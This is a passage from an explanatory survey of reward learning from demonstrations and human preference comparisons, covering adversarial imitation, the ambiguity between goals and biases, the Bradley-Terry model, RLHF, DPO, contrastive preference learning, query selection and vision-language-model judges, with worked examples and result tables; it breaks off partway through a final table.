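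Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm on nine simulated control tasks. The "operator" in each was a program already trained on the task's real reward, and each demonstration consisted of about 50 pairs. Average scores on three of the tasks were:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
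| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,660 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

The adversarial agent's advantage over cloning was largest when demonstrations were scarce. On Reacher, a simple task of moving a two-jointed arm to a target, cloning did better. The adversarial agent also needed 25 million steps of practice on Hopper, about 56 hours of simulated time and enough to wear out a real robot, while cloning needed none.

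The method also falls short of most of the original aim of recovering the operator's goal. Once the agent is indistinguishable from the operator, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, which gives a constant reward that can't be used to train another agent. A successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, can recover rewards that still work when the dynamics change, according to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021). But according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), adversarial methods generally don't resolve the ambiguity without stronger assumptions, such as a reward that depends only on the situation and not on the action.

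### Goals and mistakes cannot be separated by watching

All these methods assume something about how well people pursue their goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that treats the student as roughly rational might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines. Such errors are systematic, so more data will not average them out.

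It would seem natural to infer the errors along with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot do this. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which stands for all the person's skill and bias and turns a reward into a policy:

policy = p(R)

An observer sees only the policy, and any reward is consistent with it, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output what the person does. The operator on the grid may be avoiding the puddle competently, or may want to step in it and always choose the wrong actions. If the observer cannot rule out any reward, then for any policy it adopts, there is a possible reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

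When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and found that it favours the wrong explanations. The explanation that a person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway is about as short as any can be, and the explanation that they get a point for whatever they do is about equally short. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to state, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways someone's idea of a fair price. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true explanation also gives an account of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite.

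The proof that any reward fits is trivial and hard to dispute. The claim about simplicity depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. Watching the person in more environments helps with the ordinary ambiguity of the grid, but not necessarily with this problem. The learner needs an assumption about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong.

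To infer a person's goal from demonstrations, Shah and colleagues first assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, since someone who always pursues the opposite of their goal is also consistent. They therefore added the assumption either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks. Either addition rules out the possibility that the person is pursuing the opposite of their goal. They then trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the bias led to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong one, but the network's inaccuracy as a planner worsened the inferred rewards by far more than learning the bias improved them. A more accurate network might remove this engineering obstacle.

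*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Each limit excludes some rewards, and with enough varied demonstrators the remaining set can come close to the right one even if nobody performs well. However, somebody has to supply correct limits, and no limit excludes a constant reward, so the method needs a further rule to exclude it.

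A known bias can make a person's goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two prizes is worth more, so their behavior reveals nothing about the prizes. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the better prize, which reveals which one is worth more.

Other kinds of feedback can resolve ambiguities that demonstrations leave. With the box on B, asking the operator whether the robot should cross the puddle or wait distinguishes a penalty of 2 from a penalty of 200. The operator's answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies in principle. But assuming that people can usually pick the outcome they prefer is weaker than assuming that they steer a robot almost optimally.

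### People may not want a machine to act as they do

Even if we correctly infer the goal behind someone's driving, it may be the wrong goal for their car. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. At a later session, the students rode as passengers through four traffic situations, each driven in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The students rated each ride. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded driving so that students would not recognise their own.

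Nine of the 15 drivers preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation. Overall, the drivers preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), mainly when changing lanes in front of a fast-approaching car and when turning left at a junction. Yet in each situation 80–93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, and 46–67% were wrong about which style that was.

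This is a small study, and its statistical test treats about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator also gave no sensation of motion. In one situation the preference was reversed, because several students had left more room than the defensive car did. One of them complained that their own recorded driving left too much room. A later survey is consistent with the overall result, though it relied on what people said about their driving. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that most of the volunteers, who numbered 352 according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, wanted a car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves.

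The students wanted a different driving style as passengers than they used at the wheel, so better inference from their own driving would not have revealed this preference. After experiencing several styles, they could pick the one they liked, even though they had not demonstrated it and often mistook it for their own.

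## How does an agent learn from choices between two behaviours?

Most methods that learn from comparisons first learn a reward function that scores the preferred behaviours higher, then train the agent on it. Some newer methods adjust the policy directly from the comparisons.

### The first methods, 2011 and 2012

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had swarms of small robots in mind. Someone who wants a swarm to explore a building can hardly demonstrate the task, because people can't act as a swarm robot and usually don't know what each robot should do. They can still watch two attempts and say which went better. The method repeats four steps:

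1. The robot runs a policy while the expert watches.
2. The expert ranks it against the policies the robot ran before.
3. A program fits a score to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot tries out variations by itself and picks one with a high score, plus a bonus for being different, to show next.

The program sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into fewer than 1,000 typical states and scored each policy with a weighted sum of the shares of time it spent in each state. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the exit after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 for a search that consulted the expert about every variation. However, the expert was only a rule that preferred whichever policy got closer to the exit or reached it sooner, so the test involved no human error. The results also depended on how the policies were described, and the program learned very little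 when the score used the 121 weights of the robot's neural network instead.

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, compared single actions. They started from an algorithm that simulates every available action in a situation many times and keeps a training example only if one action is clearly the best. If the task is to balance a pole on a cart using 17 strengths of push, several neighbouring strengths may work equally well. The algorithm then learns nothing from that situation, even if the other strengths are clearly worse. Cheng and colleagues instead kept every comparison in which one action was clearly better than the other. They trained a classifier for each pair of actions, 136 of them for 17 actions, and combined the classifiers' votes to choose an action. Here too the comparisons came from simulations, not from people.

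The same group then worked out how to do reinforcement learning without numerical rewards. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, cite a study of medical treatment that set the reward for a patient's death at −60, an arbitrary figure. Their framework needs only a partial order, so two episodes can be left unranked when each is better in a different respect. They also point to the annotations in chess databases as a large source of human judgements without numbers. Commentators mark moves from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and use other symbols for how good a position is. An excellent move can still leave a player in a poor position, since it may only prevent immediate defeat.

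Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) introduced comparisons between short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. The expert sees two brief runs from the same starting point and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. The method then assigns higher probability to policies whose own runs more closely resemble the preferred clips. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 steps, and 25 randomly chosen comparisons were enough for the agent to learn to swing a two-link robot into a handstand. The expert was again a program, and the method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

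Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag continued their earlier work in *APRIL* (2012), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) followed the same basic approach. The main differences were that the 2017 paper used neural networks instead of hand-written features, and clips of one to two seconds instead of whole episodes. Its experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, but less than ten times as much human time because the clips were so short.

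### What to compare and what to learn

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes methods by what the person compares. When the person compares two actions in the same situation, the learning problem is easy because the program only has to pick the preferred action each time. But the person has to foresee where each action leads. For example, whether Hopper should bend its knee now depends on a jump that comes later. Comparing two situations is a little easier for the person, who still has to judge how well the agent could do from each.

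A person comparing two trajectories can see how each turned out, and the program has to work out which actions were responsible. This is harder if the trajectories start differently, because the person may prefer one only for its better start. Wirth and colleagues wrote in their survey that they knew of no algorithm that could handle this, yet the survey includes the 2017 experiments on human preferences, which trained good policies from comparisons of clips with different starting points.

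Methods also differ in what they learn from the answers:

- **A policy.** This avoids errors from an intermediate model. But Wilson and colleagues' version needs a measure of distance between clips, which is hard to define for camera images. Methods that rank whole policies need new answers for every new pair.
- **A preference predictor.** Like Cheng and colleagues' classifiers, it predicts which of two actions is better. It also gives the agent a ranking of alternatives to explore.
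- **A reward.** It can score new behaviour without further questions, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use it. However, errors in the reward carry over to the policy, and a single reward cannot represent pairs that have no winner.

Most later work with neural networks learns a reward.

### From choices to a reward

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each option a positive strength s and assumes that people choose A over B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). For example, if A is twice as strong as B, the probability of choosing A is 2/3.

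For clips, let R be the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps. R may be negative, so the model uses e^R as the strength:

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

Dividing top and bottom by e^(R_A) gives the second form, which shows that only the difference between the sums matters. Ziebart and colleagues' model of taxi routes has the same form, but its options are all possible routes instead of two clips. There too, each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

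Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then the model expects the person to choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The training loss for one comparison is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. It is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. Over the whole dataset this is the cross-entropy loss:

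loss = −average of [y × ln P(A over B) + (1 − y) × ln P(B over A)]

Here y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ if they called the clips equally good. In the 2017 experiments, people could also say they could not compare two clips, and the researchers left those pairs out.

When a person chooses clip A over clip B, training reduces the loss by pushing up the predicted rewards in A and pushing down those in B. The strength of the push is the probability that the model gave to the other answer. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the push is 0.27 when the person chooses A, and 0.73 in the opposite direction when the person chooses B. Every step of a clip gets the same push, including steps that had nothing to do with the choice, so the network needs many comparisons to learn which features matter. For example, a bent ankle may appear about as often in losing clips as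 in winning ones, so the pushes cancel, while an upright torso appears mostly in winning clips, so its predicted reward rises.

People also make slips, even when one clip is obviously better. If the sums differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and a single wrong click costs a loss of 10. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* therefore assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, the prediction falls from 73% to

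0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% = 71%

With this change the worse clip always has at least a 5% chance, so no single answer can cost more than about 3.

The choices don't determine the reward's average level. When two clips are equally long, adding the same number to every step's reward changes both sums equally, so the predictions stay the same. The 2017 researchers shifted the rewards to average zero, which was harmless because they had removed the rules that ended episodes early.

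A stronger assumption is that all choices follow a single scale. If people usually prefer A to B and B to C, the model implies that they prefer A to C even more often. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite psychological research in which people's preferences don't follow this pattern.

### Acting, labelling and fitting at the same time

The 2017 method runs three processes side by side:

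- The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
- A program takes pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person.
- Another program keeps refitting the reward to all the answers collected so far.

At first the agent moves at random, so the person can only pick the less bad of two failures. For a backflip, this might be the clip in which the robot happens to tip backwards. As the policy improves, the clips show better attempts, and the person can begin to choose clean flips over clumsy ones. The person answers the most questions per unit of time early in training, and about half as many once the agent has practised for twice as many steps.

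The reward changes while the agent is learning from it, which can make some algorithms learn poorly. The researchers therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy in small steps towards actions that have recently received more reward. On the robot tasks, they also raised the bonus for random behaviour so that the agent would keep exploring as the reward changed. The reward was the average output of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. The program showed people the pairs on which these networks disagreed most, although this did not help on every task.

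Atari games show the score on the screen, where a network could learn to read the true reward, so the researchers covered the score with a black box. In the robot tasks, they removed the penalty for large torques because people watching a video can't see torques, so their choices could not have conveyed the penalty.

### What the agents learned

Eight of the tasks used simulated robots, including Hopper. Contractors compared 700 pairs of clips for each task, and the resulting agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though less consistently from run to run. The researchers also replaced the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked clearly better. The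 researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to walk.

With 1,400 simulated answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this is because the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the agent receives reward earlier.

The seven Atari games were harder. The agents trained for up to 50 million steps, and people answered 5,500 comparisons per game. Two clips of 25 steps each make 275,000 steps in all, so people saw about half a percent of the agent's play. The results varied a lot:

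- In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated answers brought the agent level or nearly level with one trained on the real score.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, agents with simulated answers got close but learned more slowly. With human answers, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are confusing.
- In Breakout and Space Invaders, simulated answers never matched the real score. The Breakout agent reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.
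- In Enduro, a racing game, an agent exploring at random rarely manages to pass another car. People gave credit for any progress towards passing, and their agent beat the one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the real score.

In most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. They often matched agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. The researchers list possible causes, including mistakes and disagreement between contractors. They estimated that 5,000 human answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

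These tasks all have a known reward, so their results can be measured, but nobody needed human feedback for them. The backflip was the more relevant test. After 900 comparisons, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. With 800 comparisons, a simulated two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes of scenery disrupted this behaviour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the agents. The tests therefore show that the method can teach an agent a new goal, but not how well it would work with comparisons from someone outside the research team.

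### Clips or single moments, choices or scores

The researchers changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. When they collected all the answers at the beginning instead of throughout training, the agents did much worse. On the robot tasks, performance also dropped sharply when they replaced clips with single frames, which can't show whether a robot in mid-air is about to land or fall.

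Longer clips are more informative but take longer to judge. People needed some time to understand what was going on, so very short clips were not much quicker to compare. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, while each added frame contributed less information. The researchers chose clips of roughly that length.

They also tried replacing choices with scores. The simulated teacher reported each clip's true total reward, and the network learned to predict it. On the robot tasks, learning from choices worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The simulated teacher's scores were perfectly accurate, but people would score clips less consistently, which was the researchers'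 main reason for asking for choices.

### Learning without a reward model

The two-stage procedure needs a reward network, a reinforcement-learning algorithm and a lot of practice by the agent. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, replaces all this with one round of supervised learning. In a language model, the policy π gives a probability to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Training starts from an existing model, the reference π_ref, and from a common goal that *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out:

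maximise: average reward − β × (average of ln(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers)

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference, and β sets how strongly. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the next step, which is to solve for the reward:

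r(x,y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, leaving only probabilities that the computer can calculate. The program can then train the policy directly on people's choices with the usual cross-entropy loss. Suppose the policy makes one answer twice as likely as the reference does, and another half as likely. With β = 1, the model then predicts that people choose the first answer 80% of the time. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes the policy as carrying an implicit reward.

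DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model and treats a complete answer as a single choice. This suits text better than robots. Two robot clips often start in different situations, in which case Z does not cancel. Each clip also depends on how the environment responds to the robot's actions.

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to sequences of actions. They assumed that people compare two clips by regret rather than reward. Regret is how far each action falls short of the best one available.

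The two models predict different choices for the robot on its six-square grid. Suppose the floor is dry and the only reward is 10 for reaching the charger. In one clip the robot moves from D to E, towards the charger, and in the other it moves from D up to A. Neither clip contains a reward, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. But the best possible return from D is 9, and after moving to A it is 7.29. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 1.71 for the second, so the new model predicts that people will prefer the first 85% of the time. Chess annotators judge moves in much the same way when they praise an excellent move in a poor position.

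Regret also has a mathematical advantage. If the ideal policy earns a bonus for randomness, with weight α, then

−regret of action a in situation s = α × ln π(a|s)

so a program can put the policy's own probabilities into the preference model. With α = 1 and no discounting, the calculation is very simple. Suppose the policy would take the two actions in clip A with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so the model predicts that people choose A two times out of three. Training on a choice of A makes its actions more likely relative to B's.

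Hejna and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy if people really choose by regret, with the assumed kind of noise, and comparisons are unlimited. With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the recorded data. In their experiments with image-based robot control, they therefore cloned recorded behaviour first, then refined the policy using preferences. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a version that measures probabilities relative to a reference policy, as DPO does.

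On simulated manipulation tasks, contrastive preference learning matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast and using a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. Researchers have since extended direct training to other kinds of policy, such as diffusion policies in *RoDiF* (2026).

A less favourable result comes from Rajaram and colleagues, who tested another direct method, called DPPO. It first trains a network to predict people's choices, then uses the predictions to label many more recordings, and finally trains the policy to resemble the preferred ones. For comparison, they trained a reward model on the same human choices, between 100 and 500 pairs per task, and ran reinforcement learning on a fixed set of recordings. The average scores, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, were:

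| Task and recordings | Reward model | Direct method (DPPO) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, from practice | 74 | 69 | 92 |
| Hopper, partly expert | 90 | 108 | 81 |
| Walker, from practice | 74 | 47 | 78 |
| Walker, partly expert | 110 | 109 | 108 |
| Kitchen, partial | 59 | 40 | 45 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 53 | 44 | 54 |

The direct method did clearly worse on Walker's practice recordings and on one of the kitchen tasks, and better on one Hopper task. Many of the other differences could be due to chance, because standard deviations across the eight runs reached 28 points for both methods. The results also can't be applied to DPO or contrastive preference learning, which work differently.

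The learned reward may not fully explain the higher scores either. On the two Hopper tasks, its step-by-step correlation with the true reward was close to zero (0.04 and −0.09), but the agents trained on it scored 74 and 90. This is probably because this kind of training keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, which limits the damage a poor reward can do. The agents also couldn't practise, so they couldn't use the main advantage of a learned reward, which is that it can score new behaviour that nobody has compared.

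## How many comparisons are needed, and can machines supply some of them?

A person who takes three to five seconds to compare two clips can make at most 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour, and each answer provides at most one bit of information. The 5,500 answers used to train each Atari agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* therefore contain at most 688 bytes of information, about as much as a paragraph of plain text. The reward model had to learn from these answers how to score 50 million steps of play.

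Most answers carry less than a full bit. If the reward model already expects clip A to win with probability p, and is right about that probability, the average information in the answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The answer to a comparison conveys 1 bit of information on average when the person is equally likely to prefer either option, but only 0.47 bits when there is a 90% chance they prefer one of them, and 0.08 bits when the chance is 99%. Human error reduces this further. Someone who errs at random on one pair in eight conveys at most 0.46 bits per answer.

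For the Atari games, the human answers cost about as much as the computing, so the 2017 researchers concluded that methods needing even fewer answers would bring diminishing returns. But they assumed that people paid the minimum wage could judge the clips. The cost of answers would matter more if the judge had to be a doctor, or if a research group wanted to train a hundred agents.

### Reusing old experience and old answers

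In the 2017 method, the agent learned from its recent behaviour and then discarded it. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, stores this behaviour and trains on it repeatedly. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) explains that every new batch of answers changes the reward model, which makes the stored rewards out of date. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the model changes. The agent can then apply what it learns from new answers to all its stored experience, but this requires a lot of extra computing.

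PEBBLE also starts training by letting the agent explore without any human goal, rewarding it for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited. This makes the first clips that people compare more varied. Otherwise, they would have to choose between near-identical failures, because an untrained robot flops about in much the same way every time. Such exploration is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could damage itself or its surroundings.

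SURF, a 2022 follow-up, gets more training data from the same human answers. It cuts random shorter pieces out of two clips that a person has compared and assumes that the same answer still holds. This is reasonable for walking, where any half-second looks much like the next, but a shortened backflip clip may lose the landing that decided the choice. SURF also uses the reward model to label pairs that nobody has compared, and keeps only the labels it predicts with high confidence. These labels contain no new information about what the person wants, and if a high-confidence label is wrong, training on it reinforces the mistake.

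### Choosing which pairs to show

The 2017 method drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those on which its three reward networks disagreed most. Suppose the three networks give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. A person's answer then provides, on average, 0.35 bits of information about which network is right. If all three give it 50%, perhaps because the clips are equally good, the answer is just as hard to predict but provides no information about which network is right.

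On some tasks, agents did better when the researchers chose pairs at random than when they chose pairs on which the networks disagreed. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by how useful the answer would be. Disagreement can be a poor measure of usefulness. For example, the networks might disagree about two ways of lying on the floor when the robot has already learned to stand.

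*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) reports another weakness, that the networks soon stop disagreeing. In a simple navigation task, networks trained in the usual way learned nearly the same reward, and agents trained on them took overlapping routes. Networks that share a mistake can't reveal it by disagreeing. Driss and colleagues also point out that QPA, which they regard as the leading method, chooses its questions at random from the agent's current behaviour.

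Their own method, PB², makes the agents differ instead of the reward networks. It trains three agents on one shared reward. One agent simply maximises that reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting places that identify them, as long as they earn at least 90% of the first agent's predicted return. The clips then show clearly different behaviour, which should be easier for people to compare. With very few answers from a simulated teacher, the average scores on a navigation task were (higher is better):

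| Method | 4 answers | 6 answers | 8 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB² | −211 | −141 | −179 | −127 |
| PEBBLE | −324 | −156 | −196 | −165 |
| QPA | −406 | −285 | −235 | −112 |

In a maze task comparing five methods, PB² did worst with 8 answers and best with 12 or more. Each average covers only five runs, and the results varied so much between runs that many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. PB²'s clearest gain was over QPA with 4 to 6 answers.

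### Comparing whole groups of clips

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people judge many clips at once. Their program clusters similar agent behaviours and displays them in a circular chart. The user picks two groups, or accepts two that the program suggests, and says which is better. The program turns this answer into pairs of clips for training. It draws eight pairs from groups of eight and five clips, so that every clip appears at least once. When the researchers used all 40 possible pairs, policies often got stuck at a mediocre level.

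Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work taught Hopper to move to the right, using both this tool and ordinary pairwise comparison. They had 21 minutes to give feedback with each. The groupwise tool produced 86.7% more training pairs, and 10.8% of its pairs were wrong according to the true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairwise comparison. Hopper's average reward was also higher, at 1,043 against 648, but with ten people this difference was not statistically significant. Several participants found the new tool harder to use, and one called it "more cognitively demanding". The researchers also used it themselves to teach Hopper a double backflip, collecting 1,032 pairs in 34 minutes. This is about 30 pairs a minute, compared with 12 to 20 for someone who takes three to five seconds to compare each pair.

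Counting training pairs makes groupwise comparison look better than it is, because one decision about two groups generates several pairs that are all right or wrong together. Kompatscher and colleagues checked this with simulated users, limiting every method to the same number of training pairs. Groups that the program suggested then led to worse policies than ordinary pairs, with average scores of about 0 and 0.58 on a common scale. Groups that the simulated user picked led to a score of 0.92, but that user picked them by looking up their true rewards, which no real user can do. The evidence therefore supports groupwise comparison as a way to save people's time, but is less informative about whether people can find better questions than a program can.

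### What theory guarantees for well-chosen questions

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case simple enough for proofs. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and height, and people choose between recordings according to the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithm works in batches:

1. Run two policies many times and store the pairs of recordings without asking anybody anything.
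2. Stop when the stored pairs could add a fixed proportion to what the program knows about the weights.
3. Select the pairs that together would reveal the most.
4. Collect the answers to all of them, from several people at once if necessary.
5. Estimate the weights again, train on plausible rewards drawn at random around the estimate, and start the next batch.

In step 3, a pair that differs only in speed can give information only about the weight on speed. After a few such questions, a pair that differs in height gives more information, so the program selects one next.

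Schlaginhaufen and colleagues measure success by regret, here the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best one over T rounds. They proved that, with high probability, it grows no faster than

√(κ × d³ × T)

times a constant and some logarithmic terms. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Doubling the number of features can multiply the rounds needed by eight. The factor κ grows when recordings can differ enormously in quality, because an answer that is nearly certain reveals little about the size of the difference. If the total rewards of two recordings can differ by as much as 10, κ is about 22,000. These are upper limits, and a method may do much better in practice.

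The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T, so people could answer in a modest number of sittings instead of standing by throughout training. However, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer questions overall. Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in the worst case, keeping regret to the order of √T takes a number of questions proportional to T. The saving appeared only in an experiment where a simulated cart balances a pole. The algorithm matched reinforcement learning with the true reward and needed far fewer questions than the version that asked about every pair. But a program supplied the answers, and the task is one of the easiest in the field.

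Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, replaced the group of reward networks with one network and an estimate of how uncertain its last layer is. In their language-model version, that layer has only about 512 adjustable numbers, so the estimate takes little computation. The program picks a candidate that looks best under one plausible setting of those numbers. It then picks a rival, favouring candidates that are strong and those whose chances against the first are very uncertain. Giving the two criteria equal weight worked best in their tests.

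Cercola and colleagues tested the method on finding the lowest point of a function with a narrow, curved valley, using only comparisons between points. In two dimensions, its final error was 44% lower than that of preferential Bayesian optimisation, an older method. In five dimensions, it reached the older method's final error 200 comparisons sooner. In ten dimensions, the older method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the new one completed 4,000. Part of this gain comes from needing less computation rather than from choosing better comparisons, because the older method's workload grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. They also report better results than ordinary RLHF when fine-tuning a small language model with 70 million parameters.

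### Why simulated teachers flatter the methods

Most of these experiments used a simulated teacher that picks the clip with the higher true reward. It is free and instant, and it lets researchers repeat a run as often as they like. B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel published in 2021, makes the teacher less perfect. According to Abdelkareem and colleagues, it chooses clip A with probability

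P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R_A − R_B)))

Here β sets how consistent the teacher is. If A's total reward is higher by 1, the teacher picks it 99% of the time with β = 5 and 52% of the time with β = 0.1. The teacher can also give more weight to the last steps of a clip, skip pairs when the clips show too little success to compare, or reverse its answer at random with a fixed probability. In the benchmark's experiments, both PEBBLE and the 2017 method did well only when the teacher made no errors, and their scores fell considerably as its answers became more random.

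Driss and colleagues found the same with a teacher that guesses whenever two clips' returns are within 10% of each other. On a simulated walking task, PEBBLE then earned a return of about 350, QPA about 400, and PB², which shows the teacher more distinct behaviours, about 750. PB² had no clear advantage over QPA with a perfect teacher, so tests using only a perfect teacher would not have revealed the difference.

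Even an imperfect simulated teacher has advantages over a person. Its answers are based directly on the reward, including parts that a video can't show, such as torques. Its errors are mostly independent, so they tend to average out over many answers, whereas a person who misreads a camera angle will probably misread it again. Kompatscher and colleagues' participants had half an hour of training and a precise rule for judging Hopper, and still got about one pair in eight wrong. Hopper's average reward was 648 with their pairwise answers, compared with 1,221 after 400 answers from a simulated teacher, although the two experiments probably also differed in how long the robot trained.

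On most of the 2017 robot tasks, a human answer was at least half as useful as a simulated one. At that rate, a method that needs 500 simulated answers may need up to 1,000 human ones, and more on tasks that are harder to judge than walking. Human answers occasionally work better than simulated ones, as they did on the Ant robot and in Enduro.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can answer the comparison questions when there is no true reward to look up. In RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, the model receives a task description and two images, writes an analysis, then picks the image closer to the goal. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked whether having the model rank three, four or five images at once would help.

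A ranking of five images has 120 possible outcomes and so carries up to 6.9 bits, compared with one bit for a pair. To learn from it, a program can treat the ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image. If three images have predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 67% × 73% = 49%

The alternative is to split the ranking into pairs and use the usual formula. Five images give ten pairs, but the pairs overlap and together contain no more than the 6.9 bits in the original ranking.

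Katkuri and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge and trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. For comparison, they also trained it on the simulator's true reward. The success rates of the finished policies, averaged over five runs, show how far the model's judgements could replace that reward:

| Source of the reward | Model calls per run | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
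|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
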